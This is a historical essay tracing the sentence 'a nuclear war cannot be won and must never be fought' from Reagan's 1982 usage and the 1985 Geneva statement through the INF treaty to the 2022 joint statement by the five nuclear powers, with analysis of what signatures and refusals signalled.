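Soviet officials wrote the draft, and the Americans accepted it without significant changes. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* calls the result grandiloquent and argues that it obscured the central conflicts of the rivalry. The clause about advantage is an example. In *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, Arbatov, Moscow's best-known specialist on the United States, welcomed it in February 1973 as a break with an American dogma, the supposed need for "military superiority". American officials were more inclined to read it as a limit on Soviet gains in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. The words were common knowledge, but the two governments drew different conclusions from them, and Lewis's assumption of shared standards is weakest in such cases.

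The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Washington in June 1973, was more specific. Each government agreed not to threaten the other or its allies with force, and to begin urgent consultations if a risk of nuclear conflict arose. A set of principles for arms talks from the same month, published in the United Nations treaty series, repeated the wording on unilateral advantage. The October war between Israel and its Arab neighbours tested these commitments within four months. Brezhnev proposed sending a joint Soviet–American force and warned that he might otherwise act alone. The United States put its forces worldwide on a higher alert before answering him.

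Cuban troops with Soviet support then fought in Angola, and in December 1979 the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan. By 1980 many Americans thought Moscow had used the declarations as cover. Both texts had come out of détente, the policy of easing tensions. Thomas Simons, a State Department official who took notes at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Simons, 1986* (1986) that the public had come to associate détente with weakness. He thought this unfair, but Reagan had won office partly by attacking the policy.

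### Saying it separately

Both governments had publicly rejected the idea of winning a nuclear war well before they did so together. In October 1981 *Pravda* asked Brezhnev about Reagan's recent claim that Soviet leaders privately considered such a war winnable. The Soviet ambassador to the United Nations forwarded Brezhnev's reply in *Lettre datée du 21 octobre 1981, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Troyanovsky, 1981). Brezhnev said the leaders told one another what he had told the Communist Party congress that year, that counting on victory in a nuclear war was dangerous madness. He added that only someone bent on suicide would start one hoping to win, and he invited Reagan to reject the very idea of a nuclear attack as criminal.

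Reagan's claim was about what Soviet leaders privately believed, so another public statement from Brezhnev could hardly refute it. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reports that doubts persisted even though Brezhnev called nuclear war "unwinnable" several times and promised in 1982 that his country would not use nuclear weapons first. In a speech that November (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan granted that Soviet leaders had "expressed a sober view of nuclear war". Moscow had grounds for suspicion too. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in Boston Review, quotes Reagan's later recollection that some people in the Pentagon "thought in terms of fighting and winning a nuclear war".

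In a radio address on 17 April 1982, Reagan said that everyone who had governed America in the nuclear age had been forced to accept that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1982). The Geneva statement used the same words. Krepon (2019), in *The Canonical Affirmation*, dates Reagan's first use of the sentence 19 months later, to his speech of 11 November 1983 to the Diet, Japan's parliament. In that speech, Reagan said "can never be won" instead of "cannot be won" (Reagan Library, 1983).

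The radio address was aimed mainly at Americans. A campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals was gathering support, and Reagan told its followers "I'm with you" before explaining why he opposed a freeze and wanted to modernise American forces. Wittner shows that the White House took the protests seriously. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, ran an interdepartmental group that sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. Some conservatives thought the new language conceded too much, and one of them, Terry Dolan, complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

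The sentence began as reassurance for a domestic audience, from a president who was building up his nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders had little reason to treat it as new information about his intentions. Krepon notes that as Reagan spoke in Tokyo, NATO was rehearsing the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, which alarmed members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee. He judged that the speech "didn't change anything".

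Reagan tried again in his State of the Union address in January 1984. He spoke directly to the Soviet people, repeated the sentence and asked whether it would not be better to do away with nuclear weapons entirely. An essay for AFSA, the American diplomats' association, includes the reasonable guess that Gorbachev "had probably read or perhaps listened to" the speech and found it very welcome.

### Two days without a draft

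Neither side had prepared a final statement when the leaders arrived in Geneva on 19 November 1985. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, blame this on infighting in Washington over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the space-based missile shield that Reagan had announced in 1983. Officials in Moscow took the lack of a draft as a sign that the Americans weren't serious. The Soviets had also caused difficulties by demanding a concession on SDI as a condition for a successful summit. Simons recalled that they dropped the demand only a week before the leaders met.

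Reagan gave Gorbachev a more personal explanation on the afternoon of 20 November, in what both expected to be their last official session. According to the American minutes (State Department, *Cold War*, 1985), he said he might be to blame, because he had worried about how a prearranged communiqué would look. He had disliked seeing one leader read out a "pre-cooked document" for the others at an earlier economic summit.

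At the session, Gorbachev said it would distort the truth to speak of progress, and that if there was nothing to report, it was better to say so. Secretary of State George Shultz then laid out four options. The two sides could compile everything they had agreed in one document. They could make separate statements at the same place, coordinated beforehand and with some parallel language, which would have been close to matching readouts. They could announce only that they had met and would meet again, or they could speak at different sites.

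Gorbachev wanted a substantial joint document or none. He said a list of minor agreements would make no sense to people in either country. He suggested that Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, work on it, and joked that he and Reagan might take a walk in the meantime. Officials had already been trying out joint language since 11:30 that morning.

The State Department's *After dinner conversation between President Reagan and Mr. Gorbachev* (1985) records that the leaders argued over whether to speak at the ceremony. Shultz wanted both men to speak. Gorbachev feared that "an unfortunate phrase" might take away from the document, which he hoped would give both governments a basis for explaining themselves to allies and legislatures. Reagan thought silence would disappoint people, and they settled on two or three minutes each. Then Shultz reported that the drafting was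 "going backward". Gorbachev said that having no document would be better than having an "anemic" one, and both sides told their people to work all night if necessary.

Rozanne Ridgway, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry worked out the joint statement. They finished at about 6 a.m., according to Shultz's memoir, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* cites. The White House's *Joint Statement* (1985) had a release time of 10 a.m.

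### Who wanted the sentence

The State Department's historians found no formal record of that night's negotiation. The sentence doesn't appear in the minutes of the afternoon and after-dinner conversations, so the evidence about who proposed it is indirect.

Hunt and Reynolds call the 1985 sentence Reagan's formulation, which Gorbachev embraced. The National Security Archive lists it among the things Gorbachev obtained after failing to change Reagan's position on SDI. Both accounts may be right, since the words were plainly Reagan's, but Gorbachev, who had sought much more, had good reason to want them in a joint text.

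In a footnote, Hunt and Reynolds cite a letter from Reagan to Gorbachev about "the inadmissibility of nuclear war and other principles". They date it 31 November 1985, which must be an error because November has only thirty days. If the correct date is 31 October, the two leaders were already corresponding about such a principle three weeks before the summit, and Ridgway and Bessmertnykh may have had little left to settle except the wording.

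Nobody in the minutes objects to the sentence. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, the American most likely to resist an arms-control text, was absent from Geneva because Shultz had kept him off the plane. The documented haggling was about airlines. Shultz complained that the Soviet side had begun to make a cultural exchanges agreement depend on one about civil aviation. Georgy Korniyenko, the first deputy foreign minister, retorted that Shultz himself had always wanted the two as a package, and that the Americans had answered a Soviet compromise with thirty new points. Shultz wanted terms that would make the route profitable for Pan Am. In the end the two governments signed the exchanges agreement separately in Geneva and said only that they hoped for an early deal on flights. There is no sign that either side made a concession elsewhere in exchange for the nuclear sentence.

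Arms control was harder to agree on. On the afternoon of the 20th, Reagan read out a text he hoped both sides would issue. The version they published the next morning, which is in the Reagan Library, is noticeably weaker.

| Subject | Reagan's proposal, 20 November | Joint statement, 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive nuclear arms | Significant reductions, based on cuts of 50 per cent to equal ceilings | "Early progress" on the principle of 50 per cent cuts, "appropriately applied" |
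| Intermediate-range missiles in Europe and Asia | A separate interim agreement, as a step towards eliminating them all | "The idea of an interim INF agreement" |
| Space | Prevent an arms race in outer space | Prevent an arms race in space |

INF stands for intermediate-range nuclear forces. Gorbachev had told Reagan that he would accept 50 per cent cuts only if neither side opened an arms race in space. The phrase "appropriately applied" let him keep that condition without obliging Reagan to accept it.

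### What the security paragraph left open

The paragraph on security opens with the sentence about nuclear war, which joins a judgement of fact (nobody can win) to a rule (nobody may fight). Soviet leaders had wanted a promise against using nuclear weapons first for years, but the paragraph does not contain one. NATO relied on the threat of first use to deter an attack by the larger Soviet army. That may be why the two sides went on to stress preventing any war between them, "whether nuclear or conventional".

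The two sides then promise not to seek military superiority. In 1973 Arbatov had to interpret the phrase "unilateral advantage" to conclude that the United States had renounced superiority. Now the United States had accepted the word itself. But the text doesn't define it, and the two leaders had spent much of the summit disagreeing about the programme to which it most obviously applied.

Gorbachev insisted that SDI could let the Americans strike first. Even if it could not stop a full Soviet attack, it might stop the few missiles that survived an American one. Reagan replied that it would be a shield and not a spear, and offered to share it. According to Hunt and Reynolds, Gorbachev at one point burst out, "Do you take us for idiots?" The argument bore directly on the sentence, because a shield that worked well enough might let the side behind it win a nuclear war. A government could therefore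 sincerely endorse the words in 1985 while developing something that would make them false.

Their joint statement mentions neither SDI nor the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but it does repeat the aim their governments had agreed on in January 1985, to prevent an arms race in space. Reagan could accept this because he did not regard defensive weapons as part of an arms race, whereas Gorbachev thought they would start one.

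Gorbachev also saw the dispute as a test of whether Reagan believed him. According to notes by White House press staff in the Reagan Library, apparently of remarks he made after the talks, he recalled telling Reagan that the Soviet Union would not attack first. He asked why the United States then needed SDI, and why he should believe the Americans if they didn't believe him. His questions illustrate how far the two governments were from common knowledge of each other's intentions on the day they published the sentence.

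### Two victories from one text

At home, each leader emphasised the parts of the summit that suited him. Gorbachev stressed the agreement that nobody could win a nuclear war and played down the dispute over SDI. His long report of 27 November, reproduced in the Gorbachev Foundation's *Об итогах советско-американской встречи на высшем уровне в Женеве и международной обстановке* (1985), began with the survival of civilisation and the need to break the "vicious circle" of the arms race. Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had refused to give up SDI and pressed Gorbachev on human rights.

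A letter from that month on Soviet human rights violations cites Moscow's agreement in the joint statement to resolve humanitarian cases in a cooperative spirit (Reagan Library, 1985). The line is one of the shortest in the statement, but American officials evidently found it useful to have in writing.

The statement did not greatly impress the press. The Los Angeles Times' *Agreements Reported on 5 Relatively Minor Issues* described the passages on war and superiority as reaffirmations of previous promises, which was reasonable given what Nixon and Brezhnev had signed. But both governments wanted the statement read as widely as possible. They asked the United Nations to distribute it as a General Assembly document, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva*. Reagan also stopped in Brussels on his way home to brief the NATO allies,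 who are among the outside audiences for whom a published text matters most.

### From Geneva to the INF treaty

Little changed in the following months. In January 1986 Gorbachev published a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000 and gave Reagan a day's notice. Reagan was annoyed enough to stop writing his letters to Gorbachev by hand. Simons recalled that the 50 per cent cut both leaders had agreed to in principle shrank in the negotiations to somewhere in the thirties. That September Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that there had been "no movement" on the main issues since Geneva, and proposed a quick meeting.

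Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October. Gorbachev again proposed a 50 per cent cut and offered to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe if the United States kept its work on space weapons inside laboratories for ten years. They came close to agreeing to abolish whole classes of weapons, but the talks broke down over the word "laboratories". Gennady Gerasimov, the Soviet foreign ministry spokesman, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gennady Gerasimov, 1987* (1987) that Gorbachev had tried to hold Reagan to the promise in Geneva to prevent an arms race in space. Gorbachev could quote the published words, but they didn't help him because Reagan had never accepted his reading of them.

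The deadlock ended in February 1987, when Gorbachev offered to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI. According to Politburo notes quoted by Wittner, he described the offer to colleagues as "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". He and Reagan signed the INF treaty in Washington that December. It banned all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and was the first agreement between them to eliminate an entire category of nuclear weapons. In line with "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb Reagan often repeated, the treaty also allowed each side to send inspectors to the other's bases.

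Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the 1985 sentence in their joint statement at the Washington summit, calling it their "solemn conviction". They reaffirmed it in Moscow in the summer of 1988, in a statement that again acknowledged that serious differences remained (Alpha History reprints an abridged text). The wording about nuclear war had hardly changed since 1985, when it accompanied a list of hopes, but by 1988 both armies were preparing to destroy missiles.

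### Did the words change anything?

Some writers give the sentence substantial credit for this. Duke Today's *The Geneva Cold War Summit* (2015), an article centred on the recollections of Reagan's adviser Jack Matlock, calls the joint statement pivotal and a signal that the arms race was ending. It also says the statement was about the "impossibility of war", a phrase that does not appear in it. Krepon is more careful. He thinks sceptics began to take notice when both leaders used the sentence together, and believed it only when the two men started to act on it.

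Other accounts treat the sentence as a by-product of the leaders' growing understanding of each other. Hunt and Reynolds see the important event in Geneva as a fireside conversation in a pool house, where Gorbachev began to understand Reagan's hopes for SDI "on a human level" and Reagan heard how much Gorbachev feared an arms race in space. They write that four summits, and the trust that grew through them, made the INF treaty possible, and they give the sentence a single line. The National Security Archive likewise holds that the summit mattered mainly for what each leader learned about the other. The Nuclear Museum, drawing on Shultz's description of the "personal chemistry" between the two men, says explicitly that their rapport made the joint statement possible.

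What officials in each government said to one another in 1986 suggests that the sentence had not made them more willing to believe the other side would restrain itself. In February, Weinberger and other hawks dismissed Gorbachev's disarmament plan as a "publicity stunt". Reagan overruled them, but he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since long before Geneva. In the same period, a National Security Council memorandum recommended a promise not to use nuclear weapons first because it would please "disarmamenters and Catholic Bishops". Gorbachev was not counting on American restraint. That autumn he warned his advisers that without compromise the Soviet Union would be pulled into an arms race it was bound to lose.

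This evidence is incomplete. Hunt and Reynolds chose these documents to tell the story of the summits, and officials in planning offices had little reason to record that a communiqué had made them slightly less afraid. Many officials' expectations could have shifted a little and left almost no trace. Still, the people who most needed convincing seem to have been unconvinced a year later.

Trust doesn't explain everything either. After Geneva, Gorbachev praised its "spirit" but in the same period complained that Reagan had been facile and intransigent. The breakthrough came in 1987 after a Soviet concession, and the resulting treaty included intrusive inspections so that neither government had to depend on trust. Gorbachev also had other reasons to concede. Military spending took perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of Soviet output, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had given him a horrifying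 idea of what a nuclear war would do to Europe.

Historians also disagree about the role of outside pressure. Wittner credits the antinuclear movement, which influenced Congress, the NATO allies and eventually Gorbachev. John Lewis Gaddis is among those who credit the American military build-up. Gorbachev, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev and the ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin all denied that American strength had intimidated them, though they would have been reluctant to admit it. None of these explanations depends on the 1985 sentence. An INF treaty is easy to imagine without that sentence but much harder to imagine without the concession of February 1987.

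Krepon's version holds up better against this than the stronger claims do. He argues that the sentence was only talk when Reagan used it alone, but gained force once actions that required sacrifice supported it, and could then help people interpret those actions. When Gorbachev gave up more missiles than Reagan did, an official who remembered the sentence could explain it as something other than a trick. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how to measure the effect.

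Another part of the joint statement, Gorbachev's acceptance of an invitation to visit the United States, had a more visible effect. The press reported that he would come in 1986. Simons thought Gorbachev had perhaps not realised how strongly his own political establishment would want a guaranteed arms agreement before he went. For most of 1986 he could neither obtain that guarantee nor comfortably withdraw. Withdrawing would have carried "a pretty high political price", Simons said, since the Soviet Union had already suffered in world opinion for walking out of arms talks in 1983. Simons believed Gorbachev proposed Reykjavik partly to escape this position, because a meeting in a third country could produce less than a treaty and still count as a success.

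This was an audience cost, and it attached to a promise that was easy to check, since everybody would know whether Gorbachev had gone to Washington. He arrived in December 1987, a year late, and signed the treaty.

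## From refusal to reaffirmation by five nuclear powers, 2018 to January 2022

After the Cold War, leaders had little reason to repeat the 1985 sentence, and it "lay dormant for decades" (Gittings, 2022, *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*). It returned to diplomacy only when the INF treaty was breaking down. In April 2018, while Washington was accusing Moscow of violating that treaty, a commission of American, Russian and European experts called on Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin to reaffirm the sentence (Common Dreams, 2018). Six months later the Russian government took up the idea.

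### A draft without an answer

Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, raised the Reagan-Gorbachev statement in an October 2018 interview with French media. He said it "might be a good idea to reaffirm this postulate", according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. He also complained that the Pentagon's nuclear doctrine of February 2018 treated new low-yield warheads as weapons for fighting a war.

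That month Moscow sent Washington a draft joint declaration. The newspaper Kommersant later published part of it, which The Moscow Times' *U.S. Ignored Russia's Nuclear War Prevention Pact* (2019) translates as "Nuclear war cannot be won and it must never be unleashed". Washington had not replied by April 2019. When Kommersant asked why, American embassy spokeswoman Andrea Kalan said only that the United States upheld arms control with partners "that honor their commitments responsibly".

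Russian officials then began to talk about Washington's silence. Ryabkov (2019), in *Briefing for representatives of mass-media by Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov*, told reporters that American military thinking had gone back almost half a century, to a time when people thought a nuclear war was possible and could be won. He said it was therefore "not a surprise" that Washington had not answered. He spoke three days before a preparatory meeting for the next NPT Review Conference, where governments would argue about disarmament.

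In June Lavrov said, more mildly, that the Americans were considering the proposal and that a joint statement would "calm the rest of the world" (TASS). In September, a month after the United States formally left the INF treaty, Ryabkov extended the appeal to nuclear states in general, according to Al Bawaba. In November Lavrov repeated the offer to Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary who ran the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Moniz told him such a statement would be vital (TASS).

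China pursued the idea through the P5 process, an informal dialogue on nuclear matters that the five powers had held since 2009. *Dialogue on Nuclear Nonproliferation under Trump Administration* (Semenov, 2025) describes how the process stalled in 2017 and 2018, and reports that a full conference in Beijing in January 2019 ended without a joint statement. According to Kimball (2021), in *If a Nuclear War Must Never Be Fought, Then What?*, China proposed at a P5 meeting in 2020 that all five endorse the sentence, and the United States vetoed the proposal. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which had campaigned for the sentence, and he gives no details of the meeting. If he is right, the first Trump administration rejected the idea when China raised it, rather than leaving it unanswered as it had with Russia.

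The five still agreed on other things. In October 2018, the month of the Russian draft, they jointly denounced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a ban that non-nuclear states had negotiated. In March 2020 their foreign ministers issued a joint statement for the NPT's fiftieth anniversary, but it did not include the 1985 sentence.

### What a refusal tells others

Before 1985, nobody could have learned much from a president not saying that a nuclear war could not be won. After two governments had made that sentence famous and one of them had publicly asked to repeat it, silence became a choice that others could interpret.

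A refusal can be more informative than a signature. Suppose Russia thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the American government believes it could win a nuclear war. Signing requires little of a government, so suppose also that 85 per cent of governments with that belief would sign, as would 95 per cent of those without it. If the United States signs, Russia's estimate falls only from 20 to about 18 per cent. If the United States declines, it rises to about 43 per cent. Andrey Baklitskiy, a Russian arms control analyst, made the same point without numbers after the five finally issued their statement. PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022) quotes him as calling it a banality for the five to say that nuclear war is bad, but a reason to worry when "they can't even say it".

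The inference depends on how many harmless reasons a government might have for declining. If governments that think nuclear war unwinnable would also decline 15 per cent of the time, Russia learns nothing from a refusal and its estimate stays at 20 per cent. American officials said little in public about why they declined, but several reasons are on record in some form.

Kalan's answer implied that Russia's promises meant little while it was breaking the INF treaty. A second reason was North Korea. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) asserted that no US official was allowed to repeat the sentence, and that the White House reportedly feared it would send the wrong message to Pyongyang.

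The most substantial objection concerned deterrence. *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) summarises it but does not attribute it to Trump's officials. In 1985 the sentence was about an all-out war between two superpowers. Critics thought that if people now read it as ruling out nuclear use in a regional conflict, it could weaken efforts to deter a large conventional attack or even a cyberattack, and might oblige the United States to change its plans for using nuclear weapons. Since 2018, American doctrine had explicitly allowed a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The doctrine also covered more than 30 countries under American protection, and an ally facing a stronger conventional army might have wondered whether that protection still held.

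Krepon thought this got the problem backwards. Deterrence consists of threats, which provoke counter-threats, so it needs diplomacy and arms control alongside it to reassure the other side. In his view, poor leadership and the loss of treaties had weakened American deterrence. He also read the sentence as a declaration that nuclear weapons would not be used at all. If it meant that, his opponents had some reason to worry about its effect on a threat of first use. A better answer to them is that Reagan had used the sentence since 1982 while building up his arsenal, and NATO kept its option of first use throughout.

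Ryabkov's inference was also weak because Russia stood to gain from either answer. It could cite an American signature as an argument against the new low-yield warheads, and an American refusal was useful just before an NPT meeting. Officials in Washington who saw this had a reason to decline even if they did not believe they could win a nuclear war.

### Geneva again, and a telephone line to Beijing

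In February 2021, within weeks of taking office, Joe Biden agreed with Putin to extend New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, by five years. Campaigners saw an opportunity, and on 7 June signatories delivered an appeal by 34 Americans and Russians to the White House and the Russian foreign ministry, according to Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Biden-Putin summit offers a glimmer of hope* (2021). The appeal asked the two presidents to reaffirm the 1985 sentence at their coming summit.

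In a joint statement in Geneva on 16 June 2021, Biden and Putin reaffirmed the "principle" that "a nuclear war cannot be won and ...". They also announced a dialogue that would "lay the groundwork" for further arms control. The Biden administration did not explain why it had reversed its predecessor's position. The Congressional Research Service thought that reissuing the sentence might help reduce the role of nuclear weapons without foreshadowing any change in the American nuclear posture.

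Little else had changed. The 2018 doctrine was still in force, and as Kimball complained, Biden's first budget proposed money for a new nuclear-armed cruise missile, one of the low-yield weapons Trump had wanted. The United States could evidently sign without giving up anything, so the fear that the words would constrain it looks exaggerated. But Russia could also learn less from the signature for the same reason. This also suggests that Ryabkov had read too much into the earlier silence, since the United States held much the same doctrine when it stayed silent as when it signed.

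On 28 June, after a call, Putin and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle in a statement marking twenty years of their countries' friendship treaty. Gittings quotes the English version as "nuclear war has no winners and should never be unleashed". The Russian draft of 2018 also has "unleashed" in translation, so this is probably the usual Russian wording. It is slightly easier to reconcile with a policy of retaliation than "must never be fought", because a government that retaliates against a nuclear attack fights a nuclear war without having unleashed one. Gittings also noticed that the Chinese foreign ministry left the sentence out of its summary, so people in China who read only the summary would not have known that Xi had endorsed it.

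By July, Putin had made the declaration with Biden and with Xi, but Biden and Xi had not made it with each other. Some analysts told the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based group that promotes dialogue on nuclear risks, that a joint declaration including both men would be more valuable than the two separate ones, according to its paper *What is the Reagan-Gorbachev Formula?*. The American and Chinese governments each knew what the other had told Moscow, and the texts were public, but neither had told the other directly. They were still much closer to common knowledge than Chwe's would-be rebels.

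### The last two signatures

Britain and France were the remaining holdouts, and their officials avoided defending their position in public. Meier (2021), in *Why non-nuclear weapon states attach importance to a P5 affirmation*, described what they said in private. Some argued that the sentence would undercut the credibility of their deterrents. Others called it meaningless because nobody could trust China and Russia. The ELN heard similar arguments that the sentence was already implicit in policy and need not be said, and that saying it would bring pressure for changes the two governments did not want.

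These arguments conflict, but both governments could have feared an effect on their critics while expecting none on their rivals. Oliver Meier suggested they worried that a small concession to non-nuclear states would lead to demands for much larger ones. He also thought the word "won" was harder for them than for the superpowers to accept. A small nuclear force cannot defeat a large one in a long exchange, so its owner relies on convincing an enemy that it would escalate first.

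Each new endorsement made holding out more conspicuous. While only Russia and China were asking for the statement, the United States could refuse almost unnoticed. Once Biden, Putin and Xi had all endorsed it, Britain and France were the only two of the five that had not, and non-nuclear governments could ask them why. This pressure also made a signature less informative, because a government that signs to avoid the embarrassment of being the last holdout reveals little about its war plans.

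In 2021 four groups of former leaders and security experts appealed to all five governments in *Leadership groups call on P5 to jointly reaffirm*, published by the Munich Security Conference. They included the European Leadership Network (ELN) and The Elders, which Nelson Mandela founded. That December, ELN members wrote privately to the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The ELN's director later said its work had "made a real impact", according to the network's *Impact case study*, which includes no confirmation from a French official.

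Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said Russia had initiated the P5 statement. After the Geneva summit, Ryabkov had expressed the hope that all five powers would adopt the sentence. But China had proposed a five-power text in 2020, and its foreign minister, Wang Yi, had revived the proposal shortly before Biden and Putin met. Zakharova's claim is consistent with this history if Russia began the final round of drafting on an idea that China had already put to the group.

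The governments have not published the drafts, and little is known about the negotiations. In late 2021 the ELN mentioned reports that Britain and France were considering a longer version with more caveats. The final text is longer than the 1985 security paragraph, and the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought is directly followed by a sentence about the defensive purpose of nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the reports but does not prove that Britain or France wrote the added sentence.

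Gittings suspected that the five also issued the statement because they needed better propaganda against the ban treaty, which had come into force in January 2021 and had 59 ratifications a year later. They had called on other states in 2018 to "reflect seriously" before supporting the treaty, and had denied that it created any new norm. He had no inside evidence of this motive, but it would explain why governments that disagreed about so much could suddenly agree on a text about disarmament.

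The five powers meant to present the statement at the NPT Review Conference, due in New York in January 2022. When the pandemic forced another postponement, they released it anyway, on 3 January. If its only purpose had been to smooth the conference, it could have waited. Carlo Trezza, a former Italian disarmament ambassador, took the haste as a sign that the five understood how dangerous the situation had become. They may equally have wanted to publish while all five still agreed.

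### Reading the two texts together

The five leaders did not meet to announce their 2022 statement, as Reagan and Gorbachev had done side by side before cameras. Their governments published it instead. The British version, UK Government's *Joint Statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022), appeared the same day as the American one. Two American versions differ in their first line. China comes first in White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), while France comes first in the official record, White House's *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022). The editors of the official record noted that they had no original to check it against. None of this put the endorsement in doubt, since any of the five could have objected at once to words published in its name.

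The table compares the statement with the one from Geneva, which The American Presidency Project reproduces.

| Subject | Geneva, 1985 | Five leaders, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cannot be won and must never be fought | The same words |
| Other wars | Prevent "any war between them, whether nuclear or conventional" | Avoiding "war between Nuclear-Weapon States" is a foremost responsibility |
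| Military superiority | Neither side will seek it | No mention |
| Purpose of nuclear weapons | No mention | To "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war" |
| Targeting | No mention | None of their weapons is aimed at each other or at any other state |
| Reductions | "Early progress" on the principle of 50 per cent cuts | The duty to negotiate under Article VI of the NPT, without figures |

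"Nuclear-Weapon States" is the NPT's term for the P5, so the clause on other wars covers a conventional war between the United States and China, for example. It does not cover a war between a nuclear power and a country without nuclear weapons, such as the one Russia began in Ukraine the following month.

The most important addition is the clause on what nuclear weapons are for. Many campaigners wanted the five to declare that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter a nuclear attack. The leaders instead wrote "deter aggression", which can include conventional aggression, so all five could sign without changing their doctrines. In 2020, for example, Russia had reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack endangered the existence of the state.

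The five repeated older promises on targeting. Outsiders cannot check where a missile is aimed, and its crew can quickly re-aim it, so the clause does little to limit what a government can do in a crisis. The passage on disarmament is firmer than the one the foreign ministers issued in March 2020. Gittings pointed out that it restores a phrase from Article VI about ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", which the ministers had left out, though the treaty already bound all five to that wording.

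Several phrases look like concessions to particular governments. The leaders stressed "preserving and complying with" arms control agreements, which the United States had been accusing Russia of violating and Russia had been accusing the United States of failing to preserve. Their wish for a security environment "more conducive to progress on disarmament" recalls an American initiative of 2018, Creating the Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. According to Semenov, officials in Moscow regarded the initiative as a Russian idea that the Americans had repackaged. The closing promise to acknowledge "each other's security interests and concerns" resembles a condition that Ryabkov had set in 2019 for any serious work on disarmament. The PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, thought the passage on diplomacy especially relevant to Russia, which was about to begin talks with the United States and NATO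 on its demand for security guarantees.

No one has explained publicly why the promise not to seek superiority disappeared, but the sizes of the arsenals may be enough to explain it. In 1985 two roughly equal rivals could both promise not to seek a lead. By 2020 Russia and the United States each had about twenty times as many nuclear weapons as China, so they already had the superiority over China that they would have been promising not to seek.

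In its place the five said they intended to keep looking for diplomatic ways to "prevent an arms race that would benefit none and endanger all". This is a weaker statement about incentives than it sounds, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side races even though the race leaves everyone worse off. The 1985 promise about superiority more directly addressed what a government could gain by racing alone.

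### Five speakers, and four who were absent

In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev each had one other government to think about. With five governments, each holds beliefs about four others, which makes twenty beliefs about whether another government will show restraint. There are also eighty beliefs about what another government expects, either of a third government or of the one holding the belief. With two governments, there are only two beliefs of each kind.

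With more rivals, a government also has to trust each one more. If it will hold back only when it is 7/8 sure that all four others will, and it treats their decisions as independent, it has to be almost 97 per cent sure of each. In practice the requirement is lower, because France doesn't arm against Britain, for example. But if the United States needs both Russia and China to hold back, it still has to be about 94 per cent sure of each.

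With a single public text, the five governments at least do not have to rely on private assurances between pairs. But a text that five governments can sign is likely to be vaguer about conduct than one that two can sign, and doubts about conduct grow with the number of rivals.

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but they did not take part. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967, so the statement, prepared for the treaty's Review Conference, came from those five. Inviting the others would have implied a status that the treaty denies them. Their absence still leaves a gap, because China has to consider India when it decides how many weapons it needs, and India has to consider both China and Pakistan. North Korea, whose reaction had reportedly worried the Trump White House, was not asked to endorse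 the statement.

### Welcome and suspicion

Most of those who responded early welcomed the statement and wanted further action. Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, called it an important foundation. They wanted the leaders to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken use, give nuclear weapons a smaller role in their doctrines, and negotiate a successor to New START. The UN secretary-general and The Elders also welcomed it, as did the German foreign ministry, which said concrete steps towards disarmament had to follow. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, particularly valued the renewed commitment to Article VI.

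Tarja Cronberg, a former Finnish member of the European Parliament, was much less impressed. In comments collected by the European Leadership Network, she wrote that repeating the 1985 sentence did no harm, but that the five governments' own policies contradicted their claim about defensive purposes. She argued that a few hundred weapons would be enough to deter a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States had thousands. Only China had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the five had not even signed all the protocols that would bind them not to use these weapons against countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones. She concluded that the ban treaty had made the five governments feel they had to defend their monopoly.

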